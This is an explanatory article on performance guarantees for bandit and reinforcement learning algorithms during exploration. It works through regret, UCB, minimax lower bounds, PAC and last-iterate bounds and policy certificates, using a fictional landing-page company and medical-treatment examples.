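# Performance guarantees for bandit and reinforcement learning algorithms while they are still exploring

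## What is an online learning algorithm, and how is it usually judged?

An online learning algorithm acts on a live system, observes the result and uses it to make better decisions later. "Online" here means "during operation", so the term applies to a factory or a hospital as well as a website.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) introduce the subject in *Conservative Bandits* with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a little money from every click on its landing page. Its engineers have spent years refining how the page's content is chosen, but the manager suspects that some alternative would earn a good deal more and wants a learning algorithm to find it. However, Zonlex cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point in time, and the standard algorithms experiment "wildly" at first. Companies usually run an A/B test instead, which caps the loss by sending only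 a small share of visitors (say 10%) to the alternatives. But if the best two pages earn nearly the same, the test may need a very long time to separate them, and a company that stops early may miss the improvement.

### Bandits, contextual bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest model of the manager's problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. There are K actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks an arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. For Zonlex, each version of the landing page is an arm, each visitor is a round, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. An arm's expected reward is its long-run average, which here is the probability of a click. The algorithm does not know these probabilities at the start.

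The algorithm observes only the reward of the arm it chose. If a visitor ignores page A, Zonlex never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on page B. The algorithm therefore has to explore, which means trying arms to learn their value. Every such trial competes with exploitation, which means using whichever arm looks best so far.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a two-arm example in which pure exploitation fails. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. Suppose the algorithm tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 1/4, the single trial of arm 2 gives 0. The algorithm then plays arm 1 forever and never gets the observations of arm 2 that could correct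 its mistake. It loses an average of 1/4 per round compared with playing arm 2.

A contextual bandit adds information that arrives before each decision. Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, describe one that the retailer Target tested on its product pages. The algorithm chooses seven recommendation panels out of 18 and puts them in order. Before choosing, it receives a context: the product's category and price, whether it is on sale, whether this visitor has looked at it in the past 14 days, and so on. A click on a panel counts as a reward of 1. No single order of panels is best for everybody here, so the thing to learn is a policy, a rule that chooses an action given what the system observes. (In the plain bandit there is nothing to observe beforehand, and a policy amounts to a choice of arm.)

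An organisation's baseline policy is the one it already trusts and uses. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) describe it as the company's current strategy in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*. For Zonlex it is the engineers' page, and for Target it was a fixed, rule-based order of panels that was the same for every product category. A baseline is acceptable but may well be worse than the best policy, which is the reason for learning.

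In both kinds of bandit, a choice does not affect later situations. One visitor's click does not determine who visits next. In medical treatment, however, today's drug changes the patient's condition at next week's visit. A Markov decision process, or MDP, models this kind of problem. At each step the algorithm observes a state (such as the patient's vital signs), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In an episodic MDP, the process restarts after a fixed number of steps, H. An eight-week course of treatment with weekly decisions would be one episode with H = 8, and the next patient begins another. The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode. Foster and Rakhlin point out that a contextual bandit is the special case in which each episode lasts one step. They use "state" only for what the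 learner's actions can influence, and "context" for what they cannot.

### Regret

The usual yardstick for all these algorithms is regret: the total expected reward lost so far compared with always using the best policy. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes it for the plain bandit as

R(T) = T × μ⋆ − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ(a) is the expected reward of arm a, μ⋆ is the highest of these values, and a₁ to a_T are the arms played in rounds 1 to T. The amount μ⋆ − μ(a) by which one arm falls short of the best is its suboptimality gap, so regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms played. For a contextual bandit the comparison is with the best action for each context that turned up. For an MDP it is with the best policy's value in each episode.

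Suppose the algorithm chooses among three landing pages. Page A, the current one, has a click probability of 0.5. Pages B and C have click probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, which the algorithm doesn't know. The table shows one possible run of ten visitors. Its last column gives 90% of the clicks page A alone would have received by that point, which is the least the manager can accept.

| Round | Page shown | Expected reward | Regret so far | Expected total so far | 90% of page A's total |
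|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 4 | C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| 5 | A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 6 | B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.70 |
| 7 | A | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.15 |
| 8 | B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.60 |
| 9 | B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.05 |
| 10 | B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.50 |

Always showing page B would have earned 10 × 0.6 = 6 expected clicks. The run earned 4.9, so its regret is 1.1. Adding the gaps gives the same figure, since the three showings of A lost 0.1 each and the two of C lost 0.4 each. The total was below the manager's floor from round 3 to round 7 but comfortably above it by round 10. The final regret would have been 1.1 whatever order the pages appeared in, so it does not show whether the total fell below the floor along the way.

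Theorists mostly ask how regret grows as T increases. Regret is sublinear if the average regret per round, R(T)/T, tends to zero. For example, regret of √T comes to 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. An algorithm stuck on the wrong arm, as in Foster and Rakhlin's example, has linear regret, so its average regret does not tend to zero.

An algorithm can have sublinear regret and still perform very badly at the start. Slivkins analyses Explore-first, which plays every arm N times regardless of the results and then plays only the arm with the best average. With two arms and a suitable N, its regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, which is sublinear. But for T = 10,000 the suitable N is about 970, so about 970 visitors see the worse page however bad it is. Steier (2025) similarly argues in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that regret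 suits long-running systems that can tolerate occasional mistakes, but not a clinical trial, which cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges.

Regret is also hard to compute in practice, because it requires the true expected rewards, which the operator doesn't know. Rath and colleagues estimated it by training a second model on earlier data to predict the click rate of each panel, then measuring how far the panel shown fell short of the best prediction. On the website, the daily average of this estimate rose at first and flattened after three days, which they take as a sign that the algorithm had found good orderings. It may have, but an average that flattens above zero means the algorithm is still losing clicks at a steady rate, so the level at which it flattens matters too.

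### Confidence bounds and the UCB rule

To explore sensibly, an algorithm needs some measure of how wrong its averages might be. Confidence bounds supply it. They are upper and lower limits, computed from the data, that contain the true value with a chosen probability. Slivkins uses the interval

average reward of the arm ± √(2 log T / n)

where n is the number of times the algorithm has played the arm and log is the natural logarithm. The second term, the confidence radius, shrinks as n grows, and it takes four times as many plays to halve it.

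Theorems about such algorithms nearly always include the phrase "with probability at least 1−δ". The data are random, so there is always some small chance δ that unusual results make the intervals fail. If δ = 0.05 and the whole experiment were repeated many times, then in at least 95% of the repetitions every interval, for every arm and in every round, would contain the true value. The guarantee does not cover the remaining repetitions. Choosing a smaller δ widens the intervals only modestly, because their width depends on δ through a logarithm. In the version of the interval that Foster and Rakhlin use, with three arms and 10,000 rounds, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 widens the intervals by about 8%.

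The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, turns these intervals into decisions. Slivkins presents the version called UCB1, which runs as follows.

1. Play each arm once.
2. In every later round, compute each arm's average reward so far and its confidence radius.
3. Add the two. The sum is the arm's upper confidence bound, the highest expected reward that is still plausible given the data.
4. Play the arm whose upper confidence bound is highest.
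5. Record the reward, update that arm's average and count, and go back to step 2.

Suppose T = 10,000, page A has had 400 views with an average of 0.50, and page C has had 100 views with an average of 0.30. The radii are 0.215 and 0.429, so the upper bounds are 0.715 for A and 0.729 for C. The rule shows page C, although it has done worse so far, because 100 views are too few to rule out that it is the better page. After eight more views at the same average, C's bound falls to 0.713 and the rule switches back to page A. The rule can choose an arm because its average is high or because its interval is wide, so it needs no separate instruction to explore.

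Algorithms that work this way are called optimistic. Suppose every interval contains its arm's true value. Then the chosen arm's upper bound is at least as high as the best arm's upper bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's true value. The chosen arm's upper bound also exceeds its own true value by at most two radii. Its suboptimality gap is therefore at most 2√(2 log T / n), so the algorithm cannot keep playing a bad arm for long. Summing over all rounds, Slivkins bounds the regret by a constant times √(KT log T). Foster and Rakhlin show that this is close to the best possible, since every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem.

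The same inequality is of little use for bounding the loss in a single early round. With T = 10,000, the bound on the gap stays above 1, the largest possible loss in a round, until the algorithm has played the arm 74 times.

Optimism also applies to the richer models. Target's system uses LinUCB, which predicts each panel's reward as a weighted sum of the context features and adds a bonus, which is larger when the context is unlike those in which it has shown that panel before. In an MDP, the intervals cover rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest value in any model that fits inside those intervals (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*).

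### Learning online and learning from a fixed dataset

An organisation that wants to avoid experimenting on live users can instead learn from records it already holds. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines offline reinforcement learning as producing a policy from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, without collecting more data. This is useful in fields such as healthcare or autonomous driving, where experiments are costly or dangerous, and it lets designers examine a new policy before anyone is exposed to it.

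The weakness is that the records usually come from the baseline policy. If Zonlex has only shown page A, its logs contain nothing about page B, even if they cover millions of visits. Kazerouni and colleagues note that, in their setting, a company may know its baseline's performance very well but know little about actions the baseline never takes. Garcelon and colleagues add that offline methods often need a baseline that explored a good deal itself.

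An online algorithm can collect the missing data. Target's system belongs in this group even though it retrains only once a day on a window of stored records, because the policy it trains today determines which clicks it can observe tomorrow. However, an online algorithm serves real people with every intermediate policy, meaning any policy it runs before it has finished learning. Kazerouni and colleagues note that reasonable online algorithms eventually find a good policy but have no guarantees for the intermediate ones. They imagine a manager who lets the algorithm handle part of the company's traffic on condition that losses stay below a threshold. If early losses exceed that threshold, the manager will switch the algorithm off, even if it would eventually have beaten the baseline.

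## Why do these algorithms often perform badly at first?

An algorithm that starts with no data has no information about which arms are better. Under the UCB rule, the confidence radii are at first far larger than the differences between the arms' mean rewards, so the algorithm in effect picks the arm it has played least and splits its plays almost evenly. It loses little reward this way if the arms are similar, but a lot if most of them are bad.

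### Ten page designs

Suppose Zonlex has ten page designs. The current one, its baseline, converts 10% of visitors into buyers. One alternative converts 12%, and each of the other eight converts 4%. These rates are invented, but a page that engineers have refined for years may well beat most untested alternatives. If Zonlex splits visitors evenly among the designs, it converts (10 + 12 + 8 × 4) / 10 = 5.4% of them, about half as many as with the baseline alone.

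The table shows UCB1 on this problem, with Slivkins's confidence radius and T = 10,000. To leave out luck, we assume that each design's observed average equals its true rate.

| Visitors so far | Shown each 4% design | Shown the current page | Shown the 12% design | Conversion rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 92 | 123 | 137 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 695 | 1,746 | 2,692 | 7.2% |

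After 1,000 visitors, the algorithm has barely improved on random choice. Around the 10,000th visitor, it converts about 8.3% of visitors, which is still worse than the page Zonlex started with. UCB1 is relatively slow because its confidence intervals have to hold for any reward between 0 and 1. Yes-or-no outcomes with low success rates vary much less than those intervals allow for, so an algorithm with tighter intervals would drop the poor designs sooner.

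Sampling error limits how much sooner. To separate two designs with true conversion rates p and q at 95% confidence, the difference between them has to exceed the margin of error, which takes about

n = 1.96² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

visitors per design. For 4% against 12%, this gives 3.84 × 0.144 / 0.0064, or roughly 90. For 10% against 12%, it gives 3.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or roughly 1,900. The gap is a quarter of the size, and that alone multiplies the number by 16. Both figures are on the low side. With exactly this many visitors, the comparison detects the difference only about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many.

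Most of the loss comes from the quick comparison. Giving all ten designs 90 visitors each uses 900 visitors and produces 48.6 expected conversions. The baseline would have produced 90, and a manager who tolerates a 10% loss needs at least 81. If the algorithm then drops the eight poor designs and alternates between the remaining two, which convert 11% of visitors on average, it needs about 1,600 more visitors to meet the manager's requirement and about 4,100 to catch up with the baseline. The slow comparison between the 10% and 12% designs loses no expected conversions relative to the baseline, because neither design is worse than the baseline.

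Algorithms that are not optimistic have the same problem. Slivkins also analyses epsilon-greedy, which sometimes picks an arm at random and otherwise plays the arm with the best average. The probability of a random pick in round t is (K log t / t)^(1/3), up to a constant. If that constant is 1 and there are ten designs, roughly the first 35 choices are all random, and the choice for the 1,000th visitor still has a 41% chance of being random.

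### A loss that no algorithm can avoid everywhere

A better algorithm can reduce the loss on many problems, but not on all of them. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a short proof of the √(KT) limit that Foster and Rakhlin describe. Every algorithm has some problem on which its expected regret is at least √(KT)/20, provided T is at least K. Theorists call this a minimax lower bound because it limits how small an algorithm can make its worst-case loss.

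The bound comes from simple problems in which every arm succeeds half the time except one, which succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε. Telling that arm from the others takes on the order of 1/ε² plays of it, and a learner that doesn't know which arm is better can give each one only about T/K plays. If ε is about √(K/T), then 1/ε² is about T/K, so the learner has barely enough plays of each arm to detect the difference. It therefore plays wrong arms in a large share of the T rounds and loses ε each time, for a total loss on the order of T × √(K/T) = √(KT). This size of ε is the hardest for the learner because a larger difference would be easier to detect and a smaller one would reduce the loss from each mistake.

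With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is about 316, so the proven minimum is about 16 lost conversions. The factor of 1/20 is loose, but the dependence on K and T is right. Audibert and Bubeck proved in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* that a modified version of UCB1 has worst-case regret of the same order. Better design can therefore improve the constant and the performance on easier problems, but it cannot eliminate the worst-case loss.

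This bound alone does not imply a disastrous first week. The hard problem for 10,000 rounds has a gap of only about 0.03, and the bound measures loss against the best arm, not the baseline. Zonlex could avoid any early loss relative to its current page by showing that page forever, but it would forgo two conversions per hundred visitors.

Garivier and colleagues' new results apply to every bandit problem and to all algorithms except odd ones such as "always play arm 1". Garivier and colleagues find three phases. At first the algorithm plays all arms about equally often, and regret grows almost linearly. A transition follows as differences between the arms become visible, and after that regret grows only logarithmically. The length of the first phase depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, for telling two reward distributions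 apart. They suggest that, at least in some cases, the phase should last about K divided by this divergence. In the ten-design example, this is about 250 visitors for a 4% design and about 5,000 for the current page, each compared with the 12% design. The durations they can prove for each arm separately are much shorter, about 3 and 60 visitors.

They also simulated Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. With six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%, average regret over 500 runs again grew roughly linearly at first. They warn that applications with many arms may never reach the logarithmic phase.

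### Late drops in Markov decision processes

In a bandit, every arm is available from the first round, so the worst experiments tend to come early. In an MDP, the learner can reach some states only after a particular series of actions, and it may not explore them until it has been performing well for some time. Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *Policy Certificates* that sharp drops in performance are common during learning, for example when the learner starts to explore a new part of the state space.

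An invented example shows how optimism can delay a drop in performance. Treatment lasts eight weeks, and each week is worth up to one point. Drug A is worth 6 points over the whole course, but the algorithm doesn't know this and starts with an upper bound of 8. Drug B is known to do nothing in its first week, but its later effects are unknown, so its upper bound is 7. The algorithm prescribes A as long as A's upper bound is above 7, and patients average 6 points. Each new patient narrows the confidence interval for A, and eventually its upper bound falls below 7. The algorithm then switches to B. If B is really worth 1 point, the value of the policy falls from 6 to 1 in a single episode, possibly long after performance seemed stable.

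Late failures can also affect some people more than others. Dann and colleagues consider medical treatment, where each patient is an episode and the patient's background is the context. The learner may soon do well for common types of patient but remain erratic for unusual ones, because it has seen few of them.

### Bad runs behind a good average

The theorems above concern expected regret, which averages over all the ways the rewards might have turned out. An organisation that deploys an algorithm gets just one run. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied how bad a single run can be. Their subject is algorithms that achieve the lowest possible rate of growth in average regret, such as Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB with intervals fitted to the type of reward. (UCB1's wider intervals put it outside this group.)

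For most continuous reward distributions, including the normal distribution, they proved that the probability of regret above x is roughly

P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a fixed fraction of T. The approximation describes the rate of decline and leaves constant factors open. It means that regret above 10,000 is only about ten times rarer than regret above 1,000. Under a normal distribution, a tenfold increase that far from the average would be practically impossible. Average regret grows like log T in this setting, but the average of squared regret grows roughly as fast as T or faster.

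Bad runs usually begin when the best arm happens to give a few low rewards early on. The arm then looks inferior, and the algorithm plays it only about log T times, too few to correct the mistake. The probability that all of those rewards are misleadingly low shrinks exponentially in log T, so it is a power of 1/T. Overrating a bad arm is far less likely to last, because the algorithm would keep playing that arm and nearly T rewards in a row would have to be misleadingly high.

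Very large regret is less likely when rewards are yes-or-no outcomes, such as clicks or purchases, than when they are continuous. For yes-or-no outcomes, Fan and Glynn's formula replaces 1/x with 1/x to the power log(1 − z₁)/log(1 − z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the success rates of the best and second-best arms. For rates of 12% and 10%, the exponent is about 1.21, so regret ten times as large is about 16 times rarer. The tail is still heavy, and the exponent approaches 1 as the two rates get closer.

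Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended the analysis to a UCB algorithm that works for much broader families of rewards. They were concerned with cases such as clinical trials, where one bad run could give many patients the inferior treatment. For rewards that take finitely many known values, such as star ratings, they found the tail's exact exponent, which matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound. For bounded rewards in general, they proved that the tail is no heavier than about 1/x, but a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. They left Thompson sampling to future work.

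The harm from a bad run depends on which page has it. If the 12% design is unlucky, the algorithm will mostly show the current page, so Zonlex misses an improvement but does no worse than before. If the current page were the best of the ten and had the same bad luck, Zonlex would show a worse page for a long time. Years of records on the current page would make this much less likely, if the algorithm uses them.

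Correlated rewards make the tail even heavier. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the second-best arm 70%. With independent outcomes, the exponent is 1.34. If the best arm instead succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure, its average success rate is still 80%, but the exponent falls to 0.58. When the exponent is below 1, even average regret grows as a power of T.

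Fan and Glynn propose exploring more. Multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b raises the exponent to at least 1 + b and multiplies the leading term of average regret by the same factor. Doubling exploration would make regret ten times as large about a hundred times rarer, and would roughly double average regret. That seems worthwhile for a long-running system, but it also sends more early visitors to poor designs, so it doesn't help an organisation whose main worry is the first month.

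### When greedy choices are enough

One way to try to avoid the early losses from exploration is to use a greedy algorithm, which always plays the arm with the highest estimated reward. In a bandit without contexts, a greedy algorithm can get stuck after one unlucky trial, as in Foster and Rakhlin's two-arm example. With contexts, the arm with the highest estimate differs from user to user, and this variety can produce the data that the algorithm would otherwise need to explore to get.

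Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that the greedy algorithm's regret grows only as log T under these conditions:

- There are two arms.
- Each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the context's features, with unknown weights. (A similar result covers models such as logistic regression.)
- The contexts are bounded, and each is an independent draw from the same distribution.
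- Few users are close calls. The share of users for whom the two arms' expected rewards differ by less than κ is at most proportional to κ. Without this "margin condition" the algorithm still learns, but regret can grow as fast as √T.
- The contexts satisfy "covariate diversity". However the algorithm's current estimates divide users between the two arms, the users assigned to each arm still vary in every feature and combination of features.

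The last condition is the main reason the greedy algorithm succeeds. Suppose the only feature is +1 for returning visitors and −1 for new ones, with equal numbers of each. An arm's expected reward is its weight times this feature, so whichever arm looks better for returning visitors must look worse for new ones. The greedy algorithm therefore plays each arm half the time, however wrong its estimates are, and collects the data needed to correct them.

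However, covariate diversity fails if the model includes a constant term, which allows one page to be better for everybody, and practical models usually include one. The estimates can then favour page A for both new and returning visitors, and the algorithm may never show page B again. Bastani and colleagues prove that, without covariate diversity or with more than two arms, the greedy algorithm still succeeds with some probability, but it can also fail and have linear regret.

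Greedy often does well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues (2018) on 524 public datasets, in which greedy had lower total regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. But low total regret doesn't guarantee good early decisions. Greedy also starts without data, so its first estimates are mostly noise.

Since an operator usually can't tell beforehand whether the conditions hold, Bastani and colleagues also propose Greedy-First. It starts greedily and repeatedly tests whether each arm is receiving varied enough contexts for its estimates to converge at the right rate. If an arm fails the test, the algorithm switches to a standard exploring method. Regret therefore stays logarithmic even without covariate diversity and with more than two arms. When an arm fails, the operator can also decide whether it is worth exploring or should be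 dropped on the evidence so far.

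## What could a guarantee during learning promise?

A bound on total regret does not show whether the losses are few and large or many and small. A regret of 50 could come from 100 rounds that each lose 0.5, or from 10,000 rounds that each lose 0.005. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that in drug treatment the first case could mean a few severe complications and the second many minor side effects. They also show that an algorithm can satisfy a regret bound and still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment, provided those patients become rarer over time. This is possible because even the best regret bounds keep growing with the number of episodes.

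### Counting the bad rounds

A PAC bound (short for "probably approximately correct") limits the number of bad rounds instead of the total loss. The operator chooses an accuracy ε, and every round whose suboptimality gap exceeds ε counts as a mistake. Let N(ε) be the number of mistakes over the algorithm's whole lifetime. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if

N(ε) ≤ F(ε, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ

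where F grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ). If ε = 0.05 and F = 2,000, for example, at most 2,000 visitors will ever see a page that is more than five percentage points worse than the best one. Steier uses the term in a slightly different sense, in which the algorithm must output a policy within ε of the best after a fixed number of episodes. That version places no limit on the policies it runs before then.

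Losses smaller than ε don't count, so an algorithm that loses ε/2 in every round forever is still PAC. Many PAC algorithms do this, because they stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill therefore proposed uniform-PAC, which requires the bound to hold for every ε at once:

N(ε) ≤ F(ε, δ) for all ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ

Suppose F = 100/ε². Then at most 400 rounds have a gap above 0.5, at most 10,000 have a gap above 0.1, and at most a million have a gap above 0.01. The algorithm cannot settle at any fixed loss, so its policies converge to the best one. The bound also limits regret, because adding up the gaps of all rounds gives the same result as adding up N(ε) over all values of ε:

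R(T) ≤ ∫ min{T, F(ε, δ)} dε

With T = 10,000 and gaps of at most 1, this comes to 1,900. For larger T it grows like √T, which is the best possible rate.

However, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill prove that no algorithm can have both a PAC bound for small ε (a finite limit on mistakes) and sublinear expected regret on every two-armed bandit. To satisfy the PAC bound, the algorithm must at some point stop trying the arm that looks worse. In a slightly different bandit that arm is the better one, and there is some chance that the algorithm abandons it because of unrepresentative data. It then loses a fixed amount in every round forever, and even a small chance of this makes the expected regret linear. A regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ avoids the conflict because it excludes those runs. An operator who chooses a PAC-style guarantee therefore accepts a small chance that the algorithm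 never recovers.

Uniform-PAC algorithms exist for MDPs as well as bandits. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill built one called UBEV for episodic MDPs with a limited number of states. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) has a similar theorem for larger problems in which state changes are deterministic and policy values are linear in known features, although the theorem counts only gaps larger than the sum of ε and a fixed error term.

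None of these bounds limits when the mistakes happen. If an algorithm may make 400 mistakes with gaps above 0.5, the 400th could come after a million good rounds.

### Bounding the gap in every round

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, define a promise that does depend on time. An algorithm has a uniform last-iterate guarantee, or ULI, if

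gap in round t ≤ F(δ, t) for every t, with probability at least 1 − δ

where F is a power of log t multiplied by a power of 1/t. ("Last iterate" means the policy in use now, as opposed to an average over past policies.) If F shrinks to zero, a policy that was acceptable in round 100 may be too poor for round 10,000. Liu and colleagues have clinical trials in mind, where later patients should benefit from what earlier patients' results have shown.

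The fastest possible rate is about 1/√t. If an algorithm could guarantee a gap of at most 1/t^0.6 in every round of every bandit problem, its gaps over T rounds would add up to regret of at most order T^0.4. No such algorithm exists, because every algorithm has regret of at least order √T on some problem.

Algorithms that permanently drop bad arms reach the 1/√t rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The simplest is successive elimination:

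1. Start with all K arms active.
2. Play the active arm with the fewest plays so far.
3. Compute each active arm's average and its confidence radius, √(log(4Kn²/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has played that arm.
4. Drop any arm whose upper confidence bound is below another active arm's lower confidence bound. Go back to step 2.

As long as the confidence intervals hold, the algorithm never drops the best arm. It plays the active arms in turn, so by round t it has played each at least about t/K times, and their radii are of order √(K/t) or smaller. An arm with a much larger gap would already have failed the test in step 4. Every active arm therefore has a gap at most of order √(K/t), up to the logarithm, and the algorithm never plays a dropped arm again.

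Optimistic algorithms never permanently rule out an arm. Those designed without a fixed number of rounds usually include the round number t in the bonus they add to each arm's average, for example √(log(2t²/δ) / n). While an arm is idle, its play count n stays fixed but t keeps rising, so its bonus grows without limit and the algorithm must eventually play it again. Each replay adds regret equal to the arm's full gap, which eventually exceeds any per-round bound that shrinks to zero. The replays become rare, however. For an arm with a gap of 0.5, the next one comes once the round number has grown by roughly 13%, so near round one million they are about 130,000 rounds apart.

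A later algorithm, lil'UCB, avoids this by using a bonus of roughly √(log(log n / δ) / n), which depends only on the arm's own number of plays. It plays each bad arm a finite number of times and is uniform-PAC, but Liu and colleagues prove that the last bad play can come far too late. Their example has two arms with fixed rewards that differ by Δ:

- The algorithm plays the worse arm only if that arm's bonus exceeds the better arm's bonus by at least Δ.
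- Just before its last play, the worse arm's bonus is only slightly above Δ. The excess is of order Δ².
- The better arm's bonus must therefore have fallen to order Δ² by then. Since bonuses shrink like 1/√n, this takes about 1/Δ⁴ plays.

The last bad play thus happens near round t = 1/Δ⁴, when the gap is still of order 1/t^(1/4). For Δ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is round 10,000, whereas elimination would drop the arm after about 100 rounds. The proof covers any optimistic algorithm with a bonus of a similar form. It also shows that a ULI guarantee at the best rate is strictly stronger than uniform-PAC.

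However, an algorithm with a better guarantee can perform worse at first. In the example with ten page designs, assume again that every average equals the true rate. With δ = 0.05, successive elimination cannot drop any of the 4% designs until it has shown each design to about 7,700 visitors. The first 77,000 visitors see an even mix of designs and convert at 5.4%, while UCB1 averaged 7.2% over its first 10,000 visitors. Liu and colleagues likewise note that optimistic algorithms usually have lower regret at first, and that elimination overtakes them only later.

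For MDPs, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that eliminates whole policies and reaches the 1/√t rate, but it has to list every deterministic policy. With 10 states, 3 actions and 8 steps there are 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) policies, so the algorithm is not usable in practice and only shows that the rate is possible in principle.

Per-round guarantees can also be harder to achieve than guarantees about averages. For two-player zero-sum games where each player learns only from its own rewards, *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that the players' current strategies cannot approach equilibrium faster than T^(−1/4) over T rounds, although their average over time can converge at T^(−1/2). *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) recovers a rate of about t^(−1/2) in every round t when players can see each other's moves.

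### Policy certificates

Guarantees such as ULI are fixed before learning begins, so they have to cover the worst case. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann and colleagues have the algorithm report on its own policy as it learns. Before each episode, and after seeing any context such as the patient's background, it issues

- the policy it is about to run,
- a return certificate, which is an interval containing that policy's expected total reward, and
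- an optimality certificate, which is an upper limit on the policy's suboptimality gap.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all certificates in all episodes must be correct. If each of H steps gives a reward between 0 and 1, an algorithm could meet this requirement by always reporting "between 0 and H". Dann and colleagues therefore also require the certificates to become tighter, in one of two senses. In the cumulative version, the sum of the optimality certificates over T episodes stays below a bound, which implies a regret bound of the same size. In the mistake version, the number of certificates above any threshold ε stays below a bound, which implies uniform-PAC. The cumulative version is weaker because it allows large certificates to keep appearing forever, as long as they become rare enough.

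An optimistic algorithm already does half of the work. To choose a policy, it goes backwards from the last step and computes an upper value for each action in each state:

upper value = estimated reward + average upper value of the next state + bonus

The bonus reflects how little data there is on that action in that state. The algorithm picks the action with the highest upper value. To get a certificate, it also computes a lower value for the action it picked:

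lower value = estimated reward + average lower value of the next state − bonus

The return certificate is the interval between the lower and upper values at the start of the episode. The upper value is also at least as high as the best policy's true value, so the suboptimality gap is at most the width of the interval.

A person could have used such a certificate in the earlier UCB calculation, where the rule chose page C over page A. The certificate for page C would have put its expected reward between 0 and 0.729 (a click probability cannot be negative), while page A's interval is 0.285 to 0.715. A manager who wants an expected reward of at least 0.25 for each visitor would see that page C might not deliver it, and could show page A instead.

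Dann and colleagues suggest that a doctor could take over when the certified outcome for a patient is too poor, or that an automated customer service could charge less when it cannot guarantee good service. Steier recommends running a policy only if its certificate is below the tolerance, and collecting more data otherwise. Collecting that data is difficult on a live system, because if every policy with a wide certificate is blocked, the algorithm gets no data about those policies and their certificates stay wide. Someone has to decide how many uncertain policies to let through, or find the data elsewhere.

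In a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and episodes of five steps, Dann and colleagues changed the mix of contexts after two million episodes, as might happen when a regional outage sends unusual callers to a call centre. The policy's true gap and its optimality certificate both jumped. Over the whole run the two had a correlation of 0.94, although the algorithm never observes the true gap. An operator can therefore use certificates as a warning of sudden deterioration. But an operator with a fixed threshold needs certificates that are close to the true gap, which a high correlation does not ensure. Certificates also describe only the expected reward, so an individual patient can do badly under a policy with an excellent certificate.

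### Why these promises say little early on

Every promise so far, apart from the return certificate, compares a policy with the best one, which nobody knows at the start. Before the algorithm has tried an arm, no data rule out that the arm always gives a reward of 1. A valid bound on the gap between the two policies must therefore start very wide.

The ULI bound √(K log(Kt/δ) / t) has the right form but sets all constants to one. With five arms and δ = 0.05, it exceeds 1, and so rules out nothing, until about round 42. It falls below 0.1 only near round 6,700. For successive elimination, Liu and colleagues prove the bound √(14K log(4Kt²/δ) / t), which exceeds 1 until about round 1,440 and reaches 0.1 near round 214,000. None of Zonlex's ten designs is more than 0.08 worse than the best, so a bound above 0.08 can't rule out any of them. Even the bound with constants of one takes about 24,000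 visitors to fall below that level.

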